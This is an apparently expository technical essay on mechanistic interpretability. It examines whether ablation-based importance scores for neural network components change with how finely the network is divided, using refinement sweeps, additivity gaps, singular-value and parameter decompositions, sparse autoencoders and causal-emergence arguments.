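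Ren and colleagues leave open what property of the models the utility gap measures. One could test whether it is relevant to ablation by choosing feasible and infeasible partitions with the same group sizes, ablating each group, and comparing the partitions' total scores. If the totals differed consistently between feasible and infeasible partitions, the gap would contain information about which components interact.

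## What can a refinement sweep show?

In a refinement sweep, the researcher varies the fineness of the division, whereas a comparison of random partitions keeps it fixed. The researcher starts with a whole layer as one component, splits it into a few blocks, splits each block again, and continues down to single units. They ablate and score every component at every level, keeping the data, the replacement value and the damage measure the same. The components form a tree in which each parent is the union of its children.

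If every split divides a component in two, a layer of n units has 2n − 1 components across all levels, so a full sweep takes only about twice as many ablations as scoring each unit once.

The replacement value needs to stay the same across levels because changing it can affect the levels differently. Li and Subramani measured the drop in accuracy on each task under both zero and mean ablation. The two sets of drops had a correlation of 0.97 for circuits of heads and blocks. For circuits of neurons, the correlation was 0.86 or 0.80, depending on the gradient estimate used to select the neurons, although it was at least 0.97 for neurons that recurred in three-quarters of the examples. Researchers who used zeros at one level and means at another could therefore mistake an effect of the replacement value for an effect of granularity.

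The scores also have to come from real ablations, because gradient estimates for the parts of a component always sum to the estimate for the whole, regardless of the network. Kramár and colleagues mention a conjecture that these estimates get worse for larger components because a bigger change is more likely to have nonlinear effects.

The closest published method is a search that Kramár and colleagues used as a baseline. It shuffles the nodes, groups them into blocks and larger blocks, and repeatedly tests the parts of whichever block has had the largest effect so far. The aim is to find important single nodes in few runs, on the assumption that a group's effect is roughly the sum of its members' effects. In the toy layer, this search would not test the members of the pair (5 6) until late, because the pair scores 0, although both neurons have an effect. It would test the members of the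 pair (1 2), which scores 4, and find that each neuron scores 0. A refinement sweep scores both pairs and all their members, so its results include these mismatches between the pairs' scores and their members' scores.

Haider and colleagues also arrange their masks in a tree, but they train the masks to find one small circuit and don't measure the damage from ablating each component at each level.

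### How a threshold sweep differs

In a threshold sweep, the researcher ablates more and more components from a fixed list and plots the damage. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, did this for induction in three language models, each using about a billion parameters per token. Xu divided each head's attention to the token it should copy by the attention that token would get if the head spread its attention evenly. Xu then ablated every head whose ratio exceeded a threshold, and repeated this while lowering the threshold from 100 to 2.

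In Pythia 1B, accuracy fell from 4.05% to 0.25% with three heads ablated, to 0.05% with six and to zero with 11. In OLMo 1B, it fell from 1.00% to 0.05% with two heads ablated, and ablating more made almost no difference. In OLMoE, it fell from 4.80% to zero with four heads ablated. The test used 2,000 sequences, so OLMo 1B went from 20 correct answers to one.

Xu describes these as three different granularities of implementation, where "granularity" means how many heads are involved. Every point on the curves uses the same division into heads, so the curves can't show how the scores would change if heads were split or merged. A threshold sweep measures the damage function v on a chain of growing sets, while a refinement sweep measures it on a tree.

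A later point on a threshold curve is also weak evidence of how much the newly ablated heads matter. In Pythia 1B, ablating six heads instead of three lowers accuracy by only another 0.2 points, but there was almost no accuracy left to lose after the first three. Accuracy might have fallen much more if Xu had ablated the additional heads on their own.

### Where each interaction breaks

At each split, the additivity gap is the parent's score minus the sum of its children's scores:

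gap(P) = v(P) − Σ v(C), summed over the children C of P.

Add up the gaps of all the splits in the tree. Every component between the whole layer and the single units appears twice, once as a parent with a plus sign and once as a child with a minus sign, so it cancels. This leaves

v(layer) = Σ v({i}) + Σ gap(P),

where the first sum covers the single units and the second covers all the splits. The score of the layer is therefore the sum of the unit scores plus all the gaps.

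The gap at a split is the sum of the parent's interactions that span more than one child. Any set of interacting units stops sharing a component at exactly one split, so the full value of their interaction counts toward the gap at that split and no other.

Xu's experiments on a much smaller model, with 51 million parameters, provide part of a real sweep. The model had learned to retrieve a code word from earlier in a text, with 84.3% accuracy. Xu selected four of the 16 heads in its first layer and ablated them separately and together.

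| Component | Fall in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| All 16 heads | 71.4 |
| The four selected heads together | 69.2 |
| The four selected heads, one at a time | 1.2, 3.6, 7.1 and 24.7 (sum 36.6) |

Splitting the group of four gives a gap of +32.6 points, which indicates backup. The gap one level higher is unknown because Xu didn't ablate the other 12 heads as a group. It is probably small, since ablating four of those heads together made almost no difference. If ablating all 12 has no effect, the gap at that level is 2.2 points.

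This tree separates the four heads from the other 12 before separating them from each other. A random division of the 16 heads into groups of four would put these four heads together with a probability of only 1 in 455. In nearly every other tree with groups of this size, at least part of the gap would appear higher up.

A positive gap can also appear as a yes-or-no result. In *ApproxBrain*, Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026) looked for small sets of neurons that could sustain a behaviour in simulations of the fly nervous system. One of their methods removes a large block of neurons and splits the block if the behaviour fails. If the behaviour continues when each of several parts is removed separately, the method tests whether it continues when they are removed together. If it doesn't, the split has separated parts that back each other up.

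They also tried this on artificial systems of 12 units with known interactions. The joint test never failed when effects were additive, and it failed in 73% of checks when either of two units could substitute for the other. But it also never failed when two units were both essential, even though their effects overlap in that case, so passing the test doesn't establish that effects are additive.

### Two trees for the toy layer

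The only interaction in the toy layer is the 4 units of damage that appear when neurons 1 and 2 are both missing. Here are two sweeps of that layer, with the block scores in order:

| Blocks | Tree in natural order | Total | Tree in mixed order | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of eight neurons | (1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8): 6 | 6 | (1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8): 6 | 6 |
| 2 of four | (1 2 3 4) (5 6 7 8): 6, 0 | 6 | (1 3 5 7) (2 4 6 8): 3, −1 | 2 |
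| 4 of two | (1 2) (3 4) (5 6) (7 8): 4, 2, 0, 0 | 6 | (1 3) (5 7) (2 4) (6 8): 2, 1, 0, −1 | 2 |
| 8 of one | Single neurons | 2 | Single neurons | 2 |

In natural order, the gap of 4 appears at the last split, so the interaction looks like a fine-scale one between neighbours. In mixed order, the gap appears at the first split, so the interaction looks like one between two halves of the layer. The network and the interacting neurons are the same in both orders, so the block size at which a gap appears isn't enough to locate an interaction.

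The gap narrows the search, because the interacting units can't all be in the same child. In natural order, this identifies neurons 1 and 2. In mixed order, it leaves 16 possible pairs, each with one neuron from each half. To narrow these down, the researcher can take a smaller block from each half and ablate the two together. The blocks (1 3) and (2 4) have a joint score of 6 and separate scores of 2 and 0, which gives the gap of 4, while the other three combinations have no gap. Splitting (1 3) and (2 4) and repeating the test leads to neurons 1 and 2. This shortcut can miss an interaction among units in three or more of the smaller blocks.

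Testing pairs at random would be much slower if interactions are rare. In the simulation of a walking fly, Mahdavi and colleagues found no interactions in 24 random pairs. Two neurons from the known walking circuit had an interaction of −0.89, on a scale where complete failure is 1, because removing either one alone destroyed the walking rhythm.

Averaging over many random trees shows something else, namely how many units tend to interact. A set of t units stays together in a block that contains a fraction f of a large layer with probability of about f^(t−1). The average total at that level is therefore

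average total ≈ M₁ + M₂f + M₃f² + …,

where M₁ is the sum of the single-unit scores, M₂ is the sum of all interactions between two units, and so on. When a researcher halves the blocks, the contribution of pairs falls by half and that of triples by three-quarters. In the toy layer, which is small enough to need the exact probabilities, the average totals are 6, 3.71, 2.57 and 2.

A single random tree can give a result far from this average. Mahdavi and colleagues ran their splitting method seven times on the walking simulation, which has 4,604 neurons, changing only the random seed. Five runs reduced it to 148 neurons, but the other two stopped at 319 and 4,046.

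Random groups of heads can vary just as much. As a control in Pythia 1B, Xu ablated 11 random heads from the same layers as the 11 selected ones, and accuracy rose from 4% to 36%. Eight more random sets averaged 8% accuracy, ranging from 0.65% to 28%. Xu couldn't find a consistent reason for the large rise. A study that sampled only one tree could easily have based its conclusions on a group like the first.

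### Which curves look alike?

Suppose a layer of 1,024 neurons has a score of 10. The table gives the sum of the scores at each of five levels under different assumptions. The rows for interactions spread across the layer are averages over random trees.

| | 1 block | 2 blocks | 4 blocks | 32 blocks | 1,024 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effects add | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Backup between pairs across the layer | 10 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 4.2 | 4 |
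| Overlap between pairs across the layer | 10 | 13.0 | 14.5 | 15.8 | 16 |
| Overlap only within small blocks of the chosen tree | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 16 |
| Effects add, but every score is 0.006 too high | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.2 | 16.1 |
| Effects add, with independent noise (standard deviation 0.05 per score) | 10 ± 0.05 | 10 ± 0.07 | 10 ± 0.1 | 10 ± 0.3 | 10 ± 1.6 |

Backup makes the total fall as the division becomes finer, and overlap makes it rise. When the interacting pairs are spread across the layer, most of the change comes in the first few splits, because those splits separate most pairs in a random tree.

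A small error shared by all the scores has the opposite pattern. It hardly matters at the coarse levels but dominates at the finest one, which has the most components. The resulting curve is nearly the same as the curve for overlap within small blocks, and a negative error would look like backup. Shuffling the neurons into a new tree distinguishes the two explanations, because it moves the rise caused by local overlap towards the coarse levels but doesn't move the effect of a shared error. Sham ablations would also reveal most shared errors.

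Independent noise does not consistently push results up or down, but any one sweep will still drift in one direction at the fine end. Scoring the same tree on different data shows whether the drift persists.

The total can also stay flat when components interact, because backup in one part of a layer can offset overlap in another. So the researcher has to look at the gap for each split. If the gaps are real, splits with large gaps on one half of the data should also have large gaps on the other half.

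The total can also rise and then fall as the division gets finer. In the earlier example of interchangeable parts, removing two, four or eight lowered accuracy by 5, 95 or 100 points. If there are eight such parts and removing one has no effect, the totals are 100 for one block, 190 for two blocks, 20 for four blocks and 0 for single parts. The rise from one block to two looks like overlap, and the later falls look like backup. This is another reason to measure the correct answer's lead as well as accuracy.

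### What to record at each level

A total alone leaves out most of what a sweep measures. Five records for each level make it possible to compare levels later:

- **The total**, with positive and negative scores also added up separately. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026), a study of how a language model uses names as a shortcut, presents the effects of single heads in this way for each layer. A sweep would set these sums beside the effect of ablating the whole layer.
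- **The ranking of the components.** Even if the total is flat, the highest-scoring neuron may be outside the highest-scoring block.
- **Concentration**, compared with random merging. In *Deneb-Vritra*, the top 20 of 448 heads hold 44% of the summed positive effect. To judge whether blocks of heads are unusually concentrated, one can shuffle the heads' scores, add them up in blocks of the same size and recalculate the share. This assumes that effects add. Ablating the blocks of random trees gives a comparison that includes interactions.
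- **Split-half reliability**, since a level with unreliable scores can't support a ranking.
- **A floor from sham ablations.** The sham runs have to use the same code and the same number of components as the real ones, so that any shared error has the same chance to accumulate.

These records also help in deciding where to stop splitting. If reliability collapses for blocks smaller than 64 neurons, splitting further adds thousands of ablations but little information about the ranking. Where to stop may also depend on how the scores will be used. The toolkit *CircuitKIT* offers neuron-level scores partly because its pruning tools act on individual neurons and head coordinates, and a score for a whole head doesn't show which of its coordinates to remove.

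### Comparing rankings across levels

A ranking of 1,024 neurons and a ranking of 32 blocks contain different items, so they can't be correlated directly. The researcher first has to add the neurons' scores within each block, and can then compare these sums with the scores from ablating the blocks. For the natural pairs of the toy layer, the sums are 0, 2, 0 and 0, while the measured scores are 4, 2, 0 and 0. The pair (3 4) therefore ranks first by the sums, but second by ablation, behind (1 2). The toy scores are exact, so the interaction between neurons 1 and 2 must cause this difference.

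With real data, noise also makes the rankings disagree. A standard correction divides the observed correlation by the highest value that the noise would allow:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of the sums × reliability of the block scores).

If the reliabilities are 0.8 and 0.9 and the observed correlation is 0.60, the corrected correlation is about 0.71, so noise explains only part of the disagreement. The neuron scores should come from one half of the data and the block scores from the other, because quirks of shared data would raise the correlation. The formula is for ordinary correlations and is only approximate for rank correlations.

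Ablating a group of neurons together can give a more reliable score than adding up their noisy individual scores, because a sum of 100 separate scores contains 100 errors instead of one. If the neurons' effects and errors are independent, the sums are only as reliable as the single-neuron scores.

With Mishra's reliabilities for single neurons and groups of 100, the expected correlation between the sums and the group scores would be only √(0.059 × 0.781), or about 0.21, even if effects were perfectly additive. With 50 groups, the standard error is around 0.14, so perfect additivity would be hard to distinguish from no relationship. Dividing by 0.21 to correct for unreliability doesn't help, because it also raises the standard error to about 0.65.

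Rankings below the measurement floor therefore shouldn't be compared with rankings above it, because a low correlation should be expected whether or not importance depends on granularity. The researcher should start comparisons from the finest level that is reasonably reliable and leave the question undecided for finer levels.

### Bases that don't nest

Some of the most interesting comparisons don't fit on a tree. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that a layer's neurons may not have a clear meaning, and that the meaningful parts may be directions that combine many neurons. Heads, sparse features and rotated directions have no common smallest unit, so we can't add up scores in one of these bases to predict a score in another, or calculate an additivity gap between them.

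The same problem can arise inside a single MLP block. The block can be divided into hidden neurons or into output coordinates, and neither division refines the other, so two sweeps that start from the same component could end with different sets of leaves.

Such bases can be made comparable by removing the same number of dimensions from each. In Mishra's model, each head's output has 128 coordinates, so a head would be compared with 128 MLP neurons or 128 rotated directions. Mishra contrasts heads, many of which are important enough to measure individually, with single neurons, which mostly aren't. But groups of about 100 neurons also had reproducible scores, so much of that contrast may come from the number of dimensions removed.

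Ablating equal numbers of dimensions can still cause unequal disturbances, because activations usually vary far more in some directions than in others. The researcher can instead match the length of the perturbation, by measuring how far ablating a head moves the residual stream on average, then adding features or neurons to a set until ablating the set moves the stream equally far. If ablating the head moves the stream by 4 and ablating each feature moves it by 0.5, the matching set has 64 features when their directions are perpendicular and eight when their directions are all the same.

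Sparse features need extra care because each is active on only a few tokens. Even if the average lengths match, a head might disturb every token slightly while a set of features disturbs a few tokens heavily. It is better to match lengths separately for each token, or at least to report how unevenly the disturbance is spread across tokens.

Matching dimensions shows which basis accounts for more of the damage with a given number of directions, but a basis can do well because its directions carry more variation. Matching length removes that advantage and shows which directions do more damage for their size. If heads and features differ under both methods, size alone probably doesn't explain the difference.

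Ablating everything does the same damage in any two bases that cover the same activations, so one can compare how much of this damage the single-component scores account for in each basis. If the scores add up to 95% of the total in one basis and 40% in another with the same number of components, backup is probably stronger in the second, although overlap could partly offset backup in either. The part of the activation that a sparse autoencoder does not reconstruct has to count as an additional component.

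### A combined design

A researcher could test one MLP layer of GPT-2 small, which has 3,072 neurons, by cutting it into three blocks of 1,024 and then repeatedly splitting each block into four, giving blocks of 256, 64, 16 and 4 neurons and finally single neurons. The resulting tree has 4,096 components, including the whole layer. Each additional tree that groups the neurons differently requires only 1,023 new ablations, because the whole layer and the single neurons stay the same.

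| Runs | Number of ablations |
|---|---|
| The whole layer and each neuron | 3,073 |
| The blocks of 20 random trees | 20,460 |
| The blocks of one tree that groups neurons with similar activity on separate text | 1,023 |
| Sham ablations for one full tree | 4,096 |
| Ten size-matched nulls for each block of 256 or 64 in the activity-based tree | 600 |
| Total | 29,252 |

The random trees show how the scores change with block size when the grouping is arbitrary, and the activity-based tree tests whether a meaningful grouping changes the result. Each null applies the same shuffle to a block of 256 and to the four blocks of 64 inside it. This keeps the perturbations aligned and gives the nulls their own additivity gaps.

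With 100 sequences in each half of the data, the design takes about 5.9 million forward passes. If each sequence has 128 tokens, this takes roughly an hour on a processor that performs 50 trillion operations per second. A layer of Mishra's model has 8,960 neurons and would need about 85,000 ablations. Since that model is also 12 times as large, one layer would take about 35 times as much computation for the same amount of text. Mishra's whole study took about 75 hours on a faster processor, so a sweep of one layer seems feasible, but a sweep of all 28 would be a much larger project.

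The evidence would favour the view that measured importance depends on block size through interactions if the average total over the random trees changed steadily with block size, in the same direction on both halves of the data and by more than the margin set by the sham ablations. If the real gaps were also larger than the null gaps, the change couldn't be due only to larger perturbations doing disproportionate damage. If the activity-based tree had a higher total at 64 neurons per block than all 20 random trees (p = 1/21, or about 0.05), backup would be stronger, or overlap weaker, among neurons with similar activity.

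The sweep would be evidence against measured importance depending on how finely the network is divided if the totals stayed flat across levels in every tree, the gaps on the two halves of the data were unrelated, and the summed neuron scores predicted the block ranking as well as their reliability allowed. Rankings and concentration could still differ between levels, but only because the same additive effects had been grouped and counted differently. If the total changed only at the finest levels, and the sham ablations changed with it, the sweep would have reached the limit of the measurement, and the question would remain open for smaller blocks.

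## Does dependence on granularity make an importance score wrong?

Ablating a whole head and ablating one of its coordinates are different experiments, so their results can differ and both be correct. Mistakes come from using the result of one experiment to answer a question about the other. Researchers can agree on this and still disagree about which division to use. They could divide the network as finely as their measurements allow, look for separate functions inside heads, learn the parts from the network itself, or choose the division that suits their question.

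### As fine as the measurements allow

If two halves of the data rank the neurons differently, the ranking is of little use, even if neurons are natural units. Mishra's advice to score groups of at least 100 neurons follows this reasoning.

But a reliable score can be uninformative. Ablating the whole network always destroys performance, so its score is very reliable, but that score doesn't show which parts of the network matter. A division can also mislead when there is no noise. The toy layer's scores were exact, yet one way of pairing its neurons didn't reveal that neurons 1 and 2 back each other up.

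The rule is to use the finest reliable level, which excludes the whole network. Reliability is therefore a sensible minimum standard, but it can't settle which level to use, because the finest reliable level depends on the measurement as well as the network. With more text, a researcher might be able to score smaller groups of neurons reliably, even though the network hasn't changed. The rule also doesn't specify which neurons to group together.

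### Looking inside heads

If a head has several functions, its score combines them. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, tried to separate such functions in GPT-2 small using singular value decomposition, a standard way of writing a matrix as a sum:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term takes the input's component along one direction (u), multiplies it by a strength (σ) and outputs the result along another direction (v). The input directions are perpendicular to one another, and so are the output directions.

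An attention head has one matrix that determines which tokens it attends to and another that determines what it copies from them. Ahmad and colleagues decomposed these into 64 and 65 terms, respectively. They also decomposed the two matrices of each MLP block, and gave every term a mask between 0 and 1. In the copying and MLP matrices, lowering a term's mask gradually replaces its input with the input from a corrupted prompt. In the attention matrix, it only weakens the term, because mixing two prompts there could distort the attention scores. Training adjusts only the masks, to preserve the model's predictions while keeping the sum of the masks small.

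| Task | Terms removed | Original accuracy | Accuracy with masks | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 91.3% | 79% | 70% | 77% |
| Pronouns | 96.8% | 77% | 75% | 86% |
| Greater-than | 95.2% | Not reported | Not reported | 33% |

Exact match seems to be the share of prompts on which the masked model gives the same top answer as the original. The 33% for greater-than may understate how well the masked model does the task, since many years are valid and it could choose a different valid year from the original. Without an accuracy figure, it is hard to tell whether this happened.

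Ahmad and colleagues looked at one head that copies names in the IOI task. One of its terms had an average activation of +3.5 on names and −4.4 on action words such as "went". Another responded to names in general, often more strongly at the first mention, and a third responded almost entirely to the first token of the text. In the pronoun task, they changed the strength of directions that favour "he" or "she", and this reversed the model's choice every time.

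These results suggest that a head's score can combine several functions, but singular directions are also a choice of basis. They have the advantage that rotating the head's ordinary coordinates doesn't change them, because it leaves the head's overall matrices unchanged. However, singular directions are perpendicular to each other, so they may not line up with the head's functions.

Suppose a head reads two features along perpendicular directions, with equal strength, and writes them along directions 60 degrees apart. Singular value decomposition gives one term that reads the sum of the features, with strength 1.22, and another that reads their difference, with strength 0.71. Neither term matches one of the head's two original functions, and ablating either term would disturb both functions.

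Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that using fixed directions restricts what the masks can find, and that they have not fully established each direction's causal role. Still, the directions they selected preserved the model's predictions better than the strongest terms or a random baseline did, which shows that some singular directions matter more than others for a task. To test whether singular directions are better than other directions, one could train the same masks on randomly rotated directions and compare how many terms each basis needs.

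### Learning the parts from the network

Another option is to train a second system to find the parts. Sparse autoencoders do this for activations, but the features they find depend on the size of the dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether these features are canonical, which they define as unique, complete and impossible to divide further.

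They compared eight dictionaries for one layer of GPT-2 small, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features, by moving features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some of these features improved the smaller dictionary's reconstruction of the activations, so the smaller dictionary was incomplete. For example, 657 features in the 1,536-feature dictionary had no close match in the 768-feature dictionary.

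Leask and colleagues then trained another autoencoder on the directions of 49,152 features and found that many could be divided again. A feature for Albert Einstein split into parts related to science, famous people and Germany, among others. This second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the division was far from complete.

They illustrate the problem with three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six features, one for each colour and each shape. A larger one might have nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square". Training favours the larger dictionary because it needs only one active feature per input instead of two. If all nine combinations are equally common, ablating "blue" in the small dictionary affects a third of the inputs, while ablating any one feature in the large dictionary affects a ninth. The network uses colour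 in the same way in both cases, but in the large dictionary the importance of blue is split among three features.

Leask and colleagues advise researchers to choose the dictionary size that suits the task. They are unsure whether canonical units exist.

Parameter decomposition is meant to avoid arbitrary splitting by dividing the network's weights instead of its activations. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) writes each weight matrix as a sum of subcomponents. Like a singular term, each subcomponent reads one direction and writes another. But the directions of different subcomponents need not be perpendicular, and there can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns.

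For each input, small trained networks predict how necessary each subcomponent is, from 0 to 1. The method ablates the unnecessary ones by random amounts and trains the decomposition to keep the model's output unchanged. It also penalises every subcomponent predicted to be necessary.

Removing random amounts tests whether unneeded subcomponents can be removed in any combination. Suppose a decomposition replaces one general mechanism with two full copies, and marks one as necessary for text about sport and the other for text about cooking. If the test always removed every unneeded subcomponent, the output would be correct and the split would pass. If the test sometimes left the cooking copy in place on text about sport, the two copies together would produce twice the correct output and the split would fail. The split would also violate the method's requirement that subcomponents sum to the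 original weights, because the two copies sum to twice those weights.

Splitting the mechanism in half doesn't help either. Both halves would be needed whenever the mechanism was used, so the penalty would go up.

Bushnaq and colleagues tested this on a toy network that compresses five features into two dimensions and then applies an identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged. A sparse dictionary could keep dividing this step into more specialised features, but their method used only two subcomponents, the minimum for a two-dimensional identity matrix.

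An earlier method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, was less successful. In a toy network whose 50 neurons compute functions of 100 inputs, it divided the output matrix into about one component per input. The newer method found 50 subcomponents that act together as a single part. Bushnaq and colleagues attribute the earlier result to a poor setting for how many components could be active at once.

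The newer method also split this matrix into roughly one subcomponent per input when the penalty was too high. The team later traced this to an error in how the method calculated necessity. The decomposed network also reproduced the original's output badly, which was a warning sign, but a training setting had still changed the apparent number of parts.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) later extended the approach to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. This version uses random ablations and also searches for the most damaging combinations of supposedly unneeded subcomponents, then trains the decomposition to withstand them. About 10,000 of the 38,912 available subcomponents were in use, and the model needed an average of 205 at each token.

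The number of subcomponents in use stayed about the same when the decomposition was repeated with between half and four times as many available. In two comparison methods based on activations, a larger dictionary led to more features in use. The stable count is good evidence against arbitrary splitting, although similar counts alone don't show that each run found the same subcomponents.

The attention subcomponents usually spanned several heads. One pair directed attention to earlier punctuation and other text boundaries, at short distances in some heads and long distances in others. A ranking of heads would split the importance of this behaviour among those heads.

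### Do learned parts settle the question?

The requirement that unneeded parts can be removed in any combination holds only approximately. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for harmful combinations and measured how far removing them moved the language model's predictions from the original. The KL divergence, which is 0 for identical predictions, was 0.83 after 20 search steps, 3.8 after 80 and 40 after 320. Removing some combinations of supposedly unneeded subcomponents therefore changes the predictions a great deal.

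The number of parts in a circuit also depends on which ablations it has to withstand. On the sentence "The princess lost her crown", the original model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues found two circuits for this prediction:

| Subcomponents in the circuit | Probability of "her" with the rest removed | Probability under the harmful ablations they found |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.895 | Below 0.0005 |
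| 150 | 1.000 | 0.443 |

Six subcomponents are enough to produce the answer, but they leave out much of the computation that normally contributes to it. Both rows use the same model and subcomponents, so how concentrated a behaviour looks depends on more than how the model is divided.

Learned parts can interact too. In a test on closing an angle bracket, the correct token had a probability of 0.547. Ablating one subcomponent lowered it to 0.158, ablating another lowered it to 0.243, and ablating both lowered it to 0.046. The separate falls in probability add up to 0.69, more than the joint fall of 0.50, which looks like overlap. In log-probability, the separate falls add up to 2.05, less than the joint fall of 2.48, which looks like backup. Under either measure, merging the two subcomponents would therefore give a score different from the sum of their separate scores. The method doesn't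 prevent this, because its requirement about combinations applies only to parts that an input doesn't need.

Bushnaq and colleagues respond that complete robustness may not be desirable, because a search for the worst ablations can exploit random interference from unused parts and so rule out decompositions that seem good. They suggest requiring enough robustness to cover the ablations that a researcher realistically expects to perform. This is reasonable, but it means that the right parts depend partly on what someone plans to do with them. Grouping subcomponents into larger components raises the same issue, because the grouping method has a setting that trades the number of components against their complexity.

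### Letting the question decide

Research on causal emergence offers a formal argument that a coarse description can be better than a fine one, even when the fine description completely determines the coarse one. Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi (2013), in *Quantifying causal emergence shows that macro can beat micro*, compare descriptions by their effective information. To calculate it, one sets a system to each of its possible states equally often and measures how much the current state reveals about the next:

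effective information = entropy of the next state − average entropy of the next state when the current one is known.

Suppose a system has four states. From state 1, 2 or 3, it moves to one of those three at random. From state 4, it never leaves. The entropy of the next state is 2 bits, and the average entropy when the current state is known is 1.19 bits, so the effective information is 0.81 bits.

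Now treat states 1, 2 and 3 as a single state, A, and call state 4 B. The system always stays in A or always stays in B, so the coarse description is perfectly predictable and has 1 bit of effective information. It does better by ignoring random movement within A. Other groupings can do much worse:

| Description | Effective information (bits) | Information if the four original states are equally likely (bits) |
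|---|---|---|
| Four separate states | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| {1, 2, 3} and {4} | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| {1, 2} and {3, 4} | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The last column shows the main criticism, which is that the two levels use different experiments. Setting A and B equally often puts the system in state 4 half of the time, whereas setting the original states equally often puts it there only a quarter of the time. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, argues that the probabilities of the coarse states should come from those of the fine ones. In this example, that eliminates the coarse description's advantage. More generally, a theorem called the data processing inequality implies that grouping states can never increase the information under this rule.

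*Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022) accepts this point for overall effective information, but reports that coarse descriptions can still score higher on many other measures of causation. *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025) also grants that the original theory had to assume equally likely states, and proposes a version that can detect emergence without that assumption.

*Causal Emergence* (2022) makes a separate criticism, that interventions on coarse states can be ambiguous. For example, setting the system to {3, 4} is ambiguous because states 3 and 4 behave differently and the instruction doesn't specify which to use. Setting the system to A avoids this problem because the three states in A have the same effects.

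Effective information describes how a system moves between states, so these results don't directly show which neural network components to ablate. But the example shows that a coarse description can be useful when the differences it leaves out don't matter for the question. It also shows that coarseness alone doesn't make a description useful, since both groupings in the table have two states.

Researchers could still abuse this freedom by choosing whichever level gives the most attractive result. For example, reporting only source-level accuracy could hide differences between circuits that edge-level evaluation, the stricter test, reveals. To guard against this, researchers can state their purpose before choosing the level and report a finer test when their conclusion depends on finer details.

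### Matching the level to the use

A researcher who wants to prune whole heads needs scores for whole heads. It doesn't matter that a head has several functions, as long as the test data cover everything the pruned model has to do. Adding up the scores of the head's coordinates would be a poor substitute, because the coordinates may interact. To measure the effect of removing 20 heads, the researcher has to ablate all 20 together, since some may compensate for the loss of others.

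A claim that a mechanism is localised needs stronger evidence, because it is meant to describe the network and not just one division of it. If someone claims that a head contains the mechanism, the head should score clearly higher than equally large groups of coordinates drawn from several heads. The researcher should also check for parts that span several heads, like the attention subcomponents in the four-layer language model. If the claim fails these tests, ablating the head may still harm performance on the task, and that may be all someone needs to know when deciding whether to prune it.

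A neuron should be called important only if its own effect is reliable, meaning that the effect exceeds the measurement floor and appears again on separate data. A high score for a group of 100 neurons doesn't show which of them matter. A neuron that reliably scores zero may still be useful, because other neurons may compensate for its absence.

A component can be a good place to edit a model even if its importance score is low. In the same four-layer model, Bushnaq and colleagues found six subcomponents in one matrix that respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as a colon. They changed the output of one so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces. This worked, although fine-tuning on 947 examples gave a better balance between the intended change and side effects. Ablating that subcomponent might have done little damage, because the other five respond to similar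 text and could compensate, but the edit depended on the effect of changing its output.
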